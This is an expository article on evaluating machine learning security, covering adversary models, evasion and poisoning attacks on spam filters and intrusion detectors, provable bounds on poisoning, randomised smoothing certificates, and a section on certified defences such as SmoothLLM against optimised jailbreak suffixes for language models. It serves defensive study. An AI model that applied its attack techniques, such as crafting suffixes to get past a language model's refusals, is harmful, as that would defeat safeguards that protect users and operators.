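# Designer-side and adversary-side security evaluation of machine learning systems, and why an attacker's behaviour is hard to analyse in full

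## How testing against an attacker differs from ordinary testing

A security evaluation of a machine learning system estimates how badly the system can perform when somebody wants it to fail. Spam filters, malware detectors, fingerprint readers and network intrusion detectors all work under that condition because some people profit from getting past them. The study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few carefully chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter and leave the message readable.

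An evaluator can model what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and work out from that what the attacker could achieve. Alternatively, the evaluator can attack the system and see what happens. The first method needs a full account of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very hard to produce, and the results of the second depend on the data used. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) describe both problems in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. These difficulties are easier to understand after looking at how designers test a system that nobody is attacking.

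### Testing a classifier when nobody is attacking

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance an email to "legitimate" or "spam". A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match those for the training data, a set of examples whose classes people already know. The model's only input is a set of features, which are numbers taken from the email. In a simple spam filter, each feature is 1 if a given word occurs and 0 if it does not, and the model holds one weight per word. Suppose the weights are +3 for "pills", +2 for "free" and −2 for "meeting", with a constant of −1, and the filter marks as spam anything that scores zero or more. An email containing "pills" and "free" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so it goes to the spam folder.

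A model can score well on its training data by fitting accidents of those particular examples, so designers keep some examples back as test data. Chance can make the score from a single split too high or too low, so they usually use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into k parts, train k times, leaving out a different part each time, test each model on the part it was not trained on, and average the k results. Bootstrapping serves a similar purpose by drawing examples at random with replacement.

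These methods estimate how well the classifier will perform in use. The estimate depends on what Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. For an input with class *Y* and features *X*, this distribution splits into p(*Y*), the share of each class, and p(*X*|*Y*), the distribution of features within each class. Cross-validation assumes both stay the same in operation.

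A difference in class proportions between the test set and real use can by itself make an evaluation misleading. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, warn that an intrusion detector with a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 1% would still overwhelm its operators with false alarms. If one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, a million events would produce ten genuine alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. On a test set split equally between intrusions and normal events, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine.

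Data distributions also change when nobody is attacking. The content of legitimate email, for example, drifts over the years. Researchers have methods for evaluating classifiers under drift, but these measure how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, whereas a security evaluator wants to find the damaging changes before the system goes into use.

### What an attacker changes

An attacker chooses inputs with the classifier in mind, so the distribution of inputs depends partly on the model being tested. Cárdenas and Baras illustrate this with a borrowed joke that Reuters-21578, a collection of news stories that researchers have long used to test text classifiers, "never tried to evade your classifier". They add that an attacker will first violate whatever assumptions the classifier relies on.

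An average is therefore the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a filter misses 1% of spam when spammers write without regard to it. A spammer who finds one message that gets through can send it a million times. Cárdenas and Baras therefore ask for good performance under the worst attack. They count a system as secure only if it meets its target against every attacker in a stated class, so the result depends on how the evaluator defines that class.

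In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks during training, when an algorithm produces the model, from attacks during deployment, when the model makes predictions on new inputs.

An evasion attack changes an input at deployment so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The spammer with the email above can write "p1lls" for "pills", which lowers the score by 3, and add the word "meeting", which lowers it by 2 more. The total falls from 4 to −1 and the filter lets the email through. The model has not changed, and a human reader still understands the offer.

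A poisoning attack changes training data so that the resulting model errs. Biggio and colleagues describe one against a type of intrusion detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like from packets collected while the network is running, and is updated from time to time. This detector counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in each packet. An attacker who plans an intrusion can take the packets it will need, shuffle their bytes and send them during the collection period. A shuffled packet is harmless, so nobody has a reason to discard it, but it has the same byte counts as the original. Once the training data contains enough of these packets, the detector may treat their byte counts as normal and let the intrusion pass. Cross-validation on the collected traffic would probably not reveal the attack, because the shuffled packets count as normal in both the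 training and test parts.

### The four parts of an adversary model

An evaluator has to define the attacker, using an adversary model (also called a threat model), before saying anything about "the worst attack". Biggio and colleagues build their model from the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

An attacker's goal may be to get something forbidden past the system (a violation of integrity), to stop legitimate users from using it (availability), or to extract confidential information from it (privacy). The attack may target one particular email or user, or any that suits the attacker's purpose. To test the system, an evaluator has to express this goal as a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize or minimize, such as the fraction of spam that the filter accepts.

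An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model's parameters, and any feedback from sending inputs and observing the outputs. A white-box attacker knows all of this, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the feedback, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the system uses. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program does nothing against a detector that monitors only what programs do when they run.

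Evaluators favour white-box tests even though they are usually the least realistic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a catalogue of common research mistakes, recommends them wherever possible, on the old cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The paper also treats evaluating attacks on the learning itself as mandatory in security research. A white-box test gives only an empirical estimate of the worst case, because a better attack with the same knowledge may do more damage.

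Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data or only test data, how many examples they can alter, and which features they can change and by how much. The application also sets limits that numbers alone do not show. A spammer can misspell words, but the recipient must still be able to read them, and a malicious program altered to evade detection is useless to its author if it no longer works.

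If the attacker is rational, the strategy follows from the other three parts: what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The evaluator looks for the best way to change the data given all three. Against the word-weight filter, a spammer who knows the weights and may change only a few words should begin with the changes that lower the score most. These are easy to compute, partly because the model of the spammer is so narrow, with one goal, one kind of change and perfect information.

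### Reactive and proactive arms races

Designers have long waited for attacks before responding to them, a pattern Biggio and colleagues call the reactive arms race. The attacker studies the defence and finds a way round it. The designer then examines the new attacks and retrains the classifier on them or adds features that detect them, and the attacker starts again.

Biggio and Roli describe several rounds of this in spam filtering. Filters read the text of emails, so spammers misspelt suspicious words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting the whole message inside an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads the text in a picture. Spammers then covered their images with random noise, much like the puzzles websites use to block spam programs. Designers turned to classifiers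 that used the images' visual properties. Image spam later declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks. A test set collected in 2004 would have been almost no help in predicting the spam of the next three years.

In the proactive arms race, the designer plays both attacker and defender before the system goes into use. The designer identifies the likely threats, simulates the attacks, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where the damage warrants them, and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues argue for this approach. They say it makes each of the attacker's steps take more time and resources, so the system stays secure for longer with less supervision, though it does not end the race.

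In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove that a reactive defender can be competitive with the best fixed proactive defence, meaning that there is a limit on how much worse the reactive defender does. This holds provided the defender learns from the whole record of past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one. Their game-theoretic model assumes that the attacker knows the defender's strategy completely and need not act rationally. Unlike proactive defences, the reactive strategy also holds up when the defender lacks information about the attacker's incentives and knowledge.

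Testing in advance is still useful despite this result, because a reactive defender learns from attacks that have already happened. That is tolerable for a spam filter, but much less so where a single successful attack is a disaster. The result does show that a designer who prepares for attacks in advance relies on guesses about what the attacker will want and know, and those guesses can be wrong.

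### Designer-side and adversary-side evaluation

In designer-side evaluation, the evaluator starts with the system and an explicit model of the attacker, and works out what that attacker could achieve. In adversary-side evaluation, the evaluator takes the attacker's role, attacks the finished system and records the result. Insiders or outsiders can do either kind. A company whose staff try to break into its fraud detector is doing adversary-side evaluation. Designer-side evaluation could be done by an outside academic who derives the damage from a written model of the attacker.

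The labels "designer-side" and "adversary-side" are not standard. Surveys tend to sort the subject by attack and defence. *A survey on security threats and defensive techniques of machine learning* (2018) places "security assessment mechanisms" among four groups of defensive techniques, and *Machine Learning Security* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reviews evaluation methods alongside attacks and defences. *Applications in Security and Evasions in Machine Learning* (2020) describes something close to the two roles as part of its account of proactive defence, in which a designer selects an adversary model, an adversary runs penetration tests, and the designer then proposes countermeasures.

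In the closing section of their 2014 paper, Biggio and colleagues concede that their method is empirical, so its results depend on the particular data used to train, attack and test the system. In the spam example, a different collection of emails would give different word weights, and the spammer would have to change a different number of words. All the malicious traffic in their intrusion experiment came from 205 samples. Model-driven analyses avoid this dependence, they write, but "require a full analytical model of the problem and of the adversary's behavior", which may be very difficult to develop for real applications. They cite three such analyses, including one by Cárdenas and Baras.

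A full analysis of an attacker's behaviour would need a model that predicts every attack that matters and its effect. For a small case, in which the attacker controls only how often to attack, Cárdenas and Baras derive a limit on the operator's probability of error that holds for every attack frequency. Their model assumes that the attacker cannot alter the log entries that the detector reads, so the limit does not apply to an attacker who can.

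Cryptographers face a similar problem and have handled it much better. Cárdenas and Baras recommend secret-key encryption as a model because its definition of security covers every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, so cryptographers don't need to predict what an attacker will try. Machine learning has no general equivalent. Vassilev and colleagues report that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that defences tend to be adopted because they appear to work in practice.

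Experiment is appealing because it does not require a formula for the distribution of attack inputs, which is what the analyst most often lacks. Biggio and colleagues use a set of simulated attack samples instead. The evaluation then depends on data, which is why the two limitations occur together.

Simulating attacks is therefore both designer-side and empirical evaluation. It requires data and an adversary model that specifies what the simulated spammer wants, knows and may change. Pure analysis can also depend on data. In another of their examples, a detector of hidden watermarks in images or audio, Cárdenas and Baras note that the error in practice will exceed the calculated error if the real signals differ from the distribution the detector learned. A tester who attacks a finished system without writing down an adversary model still relies on an implicit one, made up of the tester's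 own skill, budget and access, and the attacks that came to mind.

A system can turn out to be less secure after deployment than a simulation predicted, and there can be more than one reason. Suppose a simulation predicts that spammers must change thirty words to get past a filter, but real spammers manage it with ten. The designer cannot tell from the predicted figure alone whether they misjudged what spammers know or can do, or whether the simulation used emails unlike the ones users receive.

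## Designer-side evaluation by mathematical analysis

A designer who can write down everything an attacker may do can sometimes prove a limit on the damage without running an attack. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that such proofs are indispensable because experiments cannot establish security. An experiment only shows what happened in the cases somebody tried, and security depends on the others too. But Kloft and Laskov doubt that any analysis could give useful results for every attack in all circumstances, so they recommend proofs about specific attacks on specific algorithms.

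### Choosing a policy against the worst attack rate

In Cárdenas and Baras's method, evaluators start with an adversary model, a set of possible designs and a way to score the outcome. They then calculate each design's expected cost against the worst attacker the model allows, and pick the design with the lowest cost.

In their simplest example, the attacker controls only how often to attack. An intrusion detector reads a computer's logs and raises an alarm for 75% of intrusions, but also for 50% of normal events. An operator sees the alarms and decides whether to investigate. Investigating a normal event and ignoring an intrusion count as equally serious errors. The attacker knows the operator's policy and chooses *p*, the share of events that are intrusions.

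An operator who never investigates is wrong with probability *p*, which the attacker can raise to 1. An operator who investigates whenever there is an alarm is wrong with probability 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.25*p*, or 0.5 − 0.25*p*, which is close to 0.5 when attacks are rare. Now suppose the operator picks one of these policies at random each time, never investigating with probability 1/5 and following the alarm with probability 4/5. The probability of error becomes

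0.2*p* + 0.8(0.5 − 0.25*p*) = 0.4.

The terms in *p* cancel, so the attacker gains nothing by changing how often it attacks. The operator cannot do better either, because if the attacker sets *p* to 0.4, every possible policy has an error of at least 0.4.

This limit does not apply to an attacker who can alter the logs. If the edits cut the detection rate to 50%, the same policy has an error of 0.4 + 0.2*p*, which approaches 0.6 as attacks become more frequent.

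The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the operator wants to avoid, but real attackers have their own aims. A spammer, for example, wants messages delivered and may not care how many false alarms the filter raises. Cárdenas and Baras point out that the assumption is safe, since an attacker with any other goal can do no more damage than the calculated limit. But it can be too pessimistic and make the design too restrictive. Modelling the attacker's real goal gives a more realistic figure, but if the evaluator gets that goal wrong, the system may do worse than predicted.

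The analysis becomes harder once the attacker can change what the detector observes. In another example, devices sharing a wireless channel are each supposed to wait a random time before transmitting, but a selfish device waits less. The analyst knows the distribution of honest waiting times and looks for the dishonest distribution that is hardest to detect at a given level of aggression. To make the problem solvable, the analyst assumes that the selfish device draws each waiting time independently of the previous ones, so the model does not cover a device that adjusts its behaviour based on what it did earlier.

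Such an analysis can still lead to a better design. In *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, Cárdenas (2006) built a detector from the wireless analysis, and it outperformed DOMINO, an existing detector based on heuristics, both in theory and in simulation.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Kloft and Laskov analysed a poisoning attack much more fully in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), and at greater length in the journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). They studied a very simple detector that several real intrusion detection systems have used. It maps each web server request to a point in feature space and computes the average, or centroid, of *n* training points. It accepts a new request if the request's point lies within a fixed distance *r* of the centroid, and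 otherwise reports an anomaly.

Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector keeps learning. Whenever it accepts a point *x*, it adds that point to the training set and drops an older one, which moves the centroid *c* to

*c* + (*x* − *x*_old)/*n*.

The designer can drop the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. Another option, called average-out, subtracts the current centroid instead of *x*_old, so the detector doesn't need to store any points. The designer can also keep every point, and then each new point has less effect on the centroid than the one before.

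The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request *A* that lies outside the sphere of radius *r*. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker always knows the algorithm and the centroid's position, and can add new points but not change existing ones. The detector discards any point outside the sphere, so the attacker has to send points it will accept that drag the centroid towards *A*. The best choice is the point where the line from the centroid to *A* crosses the surface of the sphere, because no other accepted point moves the centroid as far towards *A*.

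Under average-out, *x* − *x*_old is then a step of length *r* towards *A*, and the centroid moves by *r*/*n*. The next attack point starts from the new centroid and moves it by the same amount again. If *D* is the total shift measured in radii, then after *i* attack points

*D* = *i*/*n*.

Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest point is about as weak. If the detector keeps everything, the steps shrink to *r*/(*n* + 1), *r*/(*n* + 2) and so on, and their sum gives

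*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Turned round, this means that the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the shift. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. For a detector with 1,000 training points, the formulas give these figures:

| Shift needed, in radii | Attack points under average-out | Attack points if the detector keeps everything |
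|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | at least 198 |
| 1 | 1,000 | at least 1,719 |
| 5 | 5,000 | at least 147,414 |

Keeping everything is a weaker defence than the last row suggests. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 real exploits lay outside the sphere, and the farthest was only about 0.18 radii away. At that distance, the exponential bound adds about 10% to the attacker's work. Keeping everything also removes most of the detector's ability to adapt, which was the reason for letting it learn.

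Dropping the nearest point was even less secure than average-out in simulations with 100-dimensional data. The rule seems better because an attacker who sends many similar points will mostly replace earlier attack points. Kloft and Laskov could not derive a formula for this rule, so they computed the best next attack point numerically and simulated 500 such points against a detector with 100 training points. The shift again grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

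### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. A working web server also receives ordinary requests, which pull the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov analyse the average-out rule when each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from normal traffic otherwise.

An attack point always pushes the centroid forward by 1/*n* of a radius. A normal point pulls it back, on average, by *D*/*n*, so the pull gets stronger as the centroid moves further from its starting position. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*. The expected shift therefore never exceeds

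ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by about 0.05 radii on average, one with 20% by 0.25, and one with half the traffic by a full radius. The approach to the limit is slow as well. With 1,000 training points and 5% of the traffic, the expected shift after 1,000 arrivals is about 0.03 radii, compared with 1 for an attacker who sends all of them.

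An attack should thus fail if *A* lies more than ν/(1 − ν) radii outside the sphere. (The journal article prints this condition with the inequality reversed, just after stating the limit, but its experiments apply it correctly.) To reach a shift of *D*, the attacker needs a traffic share of at least *D*/(1 + *D*).

Kloft and Laskov checked this against 2,950 requests sampled from ten days of traffic at a German research institute, together with 69 attack instances based on the 20 exploits. The calculated share of traffic an attacker needed to control ranged from 5.5% for the easiest exploit to 15.2% for the hardest. In simulations of the hardest exploit, the attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%, close to the calculated value. The formula applies to any data that fit the model, but the distances used here come from one institute's traffic, and the required shares would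 be different for another website.

The proof also assumes that the detector starts with clean data and that normal traffic keeps the same average throughout the attack, although changes in normal traffic are the reason for updating the detector. The limit applies to the expected shift, so a single run can exceed it, though the variation becomes small when the training set is large.

The simplest version of the proof assumes in addition that the detector always accepts normal requests, even after the centroid has moved. In reality some of them would fall outside the displaced sphere, and the attacker would then meet less resistance. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a safeguard: if the share of normal requests that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, it returns to a safe earlier state. The expected shift is then at most

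(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. This version needs a further assumption, that normal traffic is distributed symmetrically around the centroid along the direction of the attack. This assumption can fail for some common ways of representing the data.

As a simplification, the proof lets the attacker use any point in feature space, even if no real web request corresponds to it. This makes the attacker stronger than a real one, who would have to find a string of bytes that matches the point. Finding one is very hard in general, and in their experiments Kloft and Laskov had to approximate by joining pieces of real requests. They accept the stronger attacker because a cautious limit is better than the wrong one they would get by underestimating the attacker.

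Kloft and Laskov analyse only poisoning. An attacker could instead leave the centroid alone and disguise the exploit as a normal request (an evasion attack), or send junk that sets off so many alarms that the operator stops paying attention. No value of ν protects against either attack.

### Certificates by randomised smoothing

The centroid detector is easy to analyse because a single line of algebra describes how it learns. No such description exists for the behaviour of a large image classifier, and methods that exactly check every possible change to an image need too much computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by ignoring the network's internals and studying only how its outputs vary when the input is noisy.

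Randomized smoothing produces certificates against evasion attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, which they call the base classifier. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common class. The designer chooses σ, the standard deviation of the noise.

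Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier gives the winning one with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. The distance is Euclidean: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who stays within this radius could change a single pixel by up to 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

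The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by some amount, which also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The analyst knows only that the base classifier gave the winning class for a share *p* of the original cloud. Of all the classifiers consistent with that fact, the one that loses most from the shift has a straight boundary at right angles to it. For this classifier, a shift of length *d* lowers the probability of the winning class from *p* to

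Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61, and at 0.64 it reaches one half, where the majority could change. Any other base classifier does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone, because for every larger shift there is some classifier with the same *p* whose answer changes.

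The proof covers every change within the radius, including those made by an attacker who knows everything about the network, so the analyst does not need to guess which attack somebody will use. This is close to the guarantees cryptographers give, except that it holds only for changes of limited size.

In practice nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on *p* with 99.9% confidence. If the network assigned 90,000 of those 100,000 copies to the winning class, the lower bound would be about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

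For everyday predictions, 100 copies and 0.15 seconds were enough, but the smoothed classifier then declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change that brings the vote close to a tie. Such a change can make the classifier decline very often, even within the certified radius, because the certificate protects the answer but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give one.

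Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. For 500 ImageNet images the results were as follows, with the noise level chosen separately for each radius:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
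| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but also obscures more of the image, so accuracy falls even without an attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so the classifier's accuracy under real attacks may be higher.

Other methods give certainty rather than the 99.9% confidence that smoothing gives. In interval bound propagation, the evaluator calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take if the input varied within the limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that this method requires special training, restricts the design of the network and needs more computation as the network grows. Another approach limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it often certifies smaller radii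 and works with fewer kinds of network.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues therefore object to the usual description of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has altered an image so that the model misclassifies it, the evaluator may still be able to certify the altered image, and the certificate then guarantees a wrong answer. A model that gives the same answer to every input would receive a certificate for all of them.

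Certified accuracy avoids this problem in a laboratory, where researchers know the correct label of every test image and count only correct answers. A company using the model has no such labels for the images it receives. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether somebody has tampered with the input. They warn that certified guarantees may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

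That seems too harsh on the mathematics, since the guarantees hold as stated, but it is a fair warning about how people might use the results. Most research is still on certifying classifiers against small changes to the input, though some recent work extends the idea to regression and reinforcement learning. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels, so an ordinary certificate is unlikely to cover it. Certificates against evasion also do not cover model theft or backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model and triggers later.

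### Certificates for language models

Text poses a further difficulty because one cannot add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that the fixed parts of a prompt, such as the template that marks who is speaking, must stay intact for the application to work. It proposes removing random parts of the prompt instead of adding noise. *AdaptDel* (2025) also replaces noise with random deletion, at an adjustable rate.

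Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content it has been trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a suffix to a forbidden request, a string of characters that an attacker has optimised to make the model comply. In 2023, Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM, a defence against these jailbreaks. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A majority vote decides whether the system returns a complying response or a refusal.

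*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally sets out the certificate for SmoothLLM, which is a lower bound on the probability that this vote blocks the attack. The certificate requires the suffix to be "*k*-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once *k* or more characters of the suffix have changed. The bound is then calculated from the probability that at least *k* of the random changes to a copy land in the suffix, and the probability that this happens in enough copies to block the attack.

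Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Vicuna models and found that it does not hold. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed but did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at about 1.3%, so on that curve no value of *k* makes the attack fail every time.

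They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after *k* changes the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. In their example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. From the fitted curve they take *k* = 6 and ε = 5%. At least six changes land in the suffix in about 98% of copies, so each copy blocks the attack with probability at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the vote blocks it more than 99.9% of the time, above the example's 95% target.

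This figure is less reliable than it looks. The definition of ε applies to a single suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates over many prompts. If a few suffixes that are unusually resistant to the random changes account for most of the 5%, adding more copies to the vote will not stop them. The curve also depends on the model and the attack, and they note that it may not apply to others. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the random changes, though they concede that an attacker could in theory do so using a substitute model.

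The certificate for images holds for any base classifier and any change within the radius, but the one for SmoothLLM holds only for suffixes that behave like those already tested. It therefore depends on attack data, which proofs were supposed to avoid. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. Its method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it could work on a closed model, and the paper reports that it also works against adaptive attacks.

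### How the assumptions compare

| Analysis | What the attacker may do | What the proof gives | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cárdenas and Baras, alarm policy | Choose how often to attack | Probability of error of at most 0.4 | The attacker cannot alter the logs, and the detector's error rates are known |
| Kloft and Laskov, limited traffic | Add training points, up to a share ν of the traffic | Expected shift of at most ν/(1 − ν) radii | The detector starts with clean data, and normal traffic keeps the same average |
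| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | Change one input by less than *R* | The same answer, with 99.9% confidence | The system uses enough noisy copies to settle the vote |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra, SmoothLLM | Add a suffix chosen in advance | A minimum probability of blocking the jailbreak | The suffix is as fragile as those in the tests |

Designers can make some of these assumptions true. They can store logs where an intruder cannot edit them. Kloft and Laskov suggest enforcing the limit on false alarms by holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, and updating the detector only once there is enough data to estimate the false alarm rate. Limiting the attacker's share of traffic is harder, although on a busy website even 5% could be expensive for an attacker to generate.

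A designer has no comparable way to make an attacker keep changes to an image within a radius of 0.64. The radius is there to make the theorem work, and an attacker who can achieve more with a larger change, or with a sticker on the object in front of the camera, has no reason to stay within it.

A certificate also applies only to the input it was computed for. The 49% in the ImageNet results describes 500 test photographs, and finding the radius for a new photograph takes another 100,000 noisy copies. Using the 49% to predict how many future images will qualify requires assuming that they resemble the test images, an assumption that ordinary accuracy figures also depend on.

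## Designer-side evaluation by simulated attacks

Designers who cannot prove a limit on the damage can still simulate attacks based on a model of the attacker and measure the effect. Biggio and colleagues set out a general procedure for this in 2014. The designer describes an attack scenario, models how the attack changes the data, generates training and test sets to match, and measures the classifier's performance in the usual way. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) adds that the designer should repeat the evaluation, where necessary, for attackers with different knowledge or capabilities.

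### Deriving the attack

To simulate an attack, the designer has to quantify the strategy that follows from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. This means specifying how the attack changes the class proportions, what fraction of each class's examples the attacker manipulates, and how the attacker changes the features of those examples.

A simple spam filter might look for four words. The weights are +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "winner", −1.8 for "meeting" and −1.0 for "invoice", and the constant is −0.5. The filter marks an email as spam if it scores zero or more. A spam email containing "free" and "winner" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0.

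The spammer wants the lowest possible score, knows all the weights, and can change a limited number of words, either by disguising a word that is in the email or by adding one that isn't. Each word affects the score separately, so the best strategy is to make the changes in order of weight, ignoring the sign:

| Words changed | Latest change | Score | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.0 | Spam |
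| 1 | Disguise "free" | 1.0 | Spam |
| 2 | Add "meeting" | −0.8 | Legitimate |
| 3 | Disguise "winner" | −2.3 | Legitimate |
| 4 | Add "invoice" | −3.3 | Legitimate |

No other pair of changes gives a score below −0.8, and no single change gets this email through, so the designer has found the best attack for this filter and this email.

A spammer who can change three words should change all three, even if the email already passes the filter after two. Biggio, Corona and colleagues assume an attacker who does this, because a designer could easily move the threshold to stop emails that only just pass. If the filter marked every email scoring −1 or higher as spam, it would catch the email that scores −0.8 but not the one that scores −2.3.

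The number of changes also depends on how evenly the filter spreads its weights. If another filter with the same constant gave no word a weight above 0.5 in either direction, a spam email with seven words at +0.5 each would score 3.0, and the spammer would need seven changes. Biggio and Roli report that, for this reason, researchers were already proposing filters with more even weights before 2010.

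Ranking the changes doesn't work for a nonlinear classifier, because the effect of one change depends on the others. The designer can instead use the gradient to find which small change to the features lowers the score most, make that change, and repeat. This often finds a strong attack, but it may miss a stronger one.

A weak simulated attack can make a vulnerable system look secure. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files against the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a nonlinear version of the detector, and Šrndić and Laskov suggested that its nonlinearity made it robust. But their attack was only strong enough to fool linear classifiers. Biggio and others then evaded nonlinear classifiers with a gradient-based attack, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that nonlinear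 PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

### Modelling the data under attack

An attacker may manipulate only some of the examples that a classifier receives. Biggio and colleagues represent this with a variable *A*, which is true (T) for an example that the attacker has manipulated and false (F) for any other. The distribution of features *X* within a class *Y* is then a mixture:

p(*X*|*Y*) = p(*X*|*Y*, *A* = T) p(*A* = T|*Y*) + p(*X*|*Y*, *A* = F) p(*A* = F|*Y*).

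Suppose spammers alter 30% of their emails, and a filter catches 95% of the unaltered spam but only 20% of the altered spam. It catches 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5% of spam overall.

The designer sets the fraction of manipulated examples, p(*A* = T|*Y*), according to the attack strategy. For untouched examples, the designer keeps the stationarity assumption and uses the data already collected. For manipulated examples, no formula is available for their distribution, so the designer uses a set of simulated attack samples instead.

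To generate a training or test set, the designer picks a class for each example at random according to p(*Y*), then decides at random, according to p(*A*|*Y*), whether the attacker has manipulated it. They then draw an example of that kind, using a formula for the distribution if one exists and otherwise sampling the stored examples with replacement. Only the data that the attacker can reach need this treatment, so the training set stays unchanged in an evasion attack and the test set stays unchanged in a poisoning attack.

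Some attacks require a modified simulation procedure. If the simulation alters each malicious example in one fixed way, it can produce at most one distinct attack sample per original example. In some poisoning attacks, such as those against Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, the best next sample depends on the current training set, so the designer has to add the samples one at a time.

The model can also represent several attacks at once, with a separate variable for each. It can represent ordinary drift as well, if the designer lets the distribution of examples the attacker has not altered change over time.

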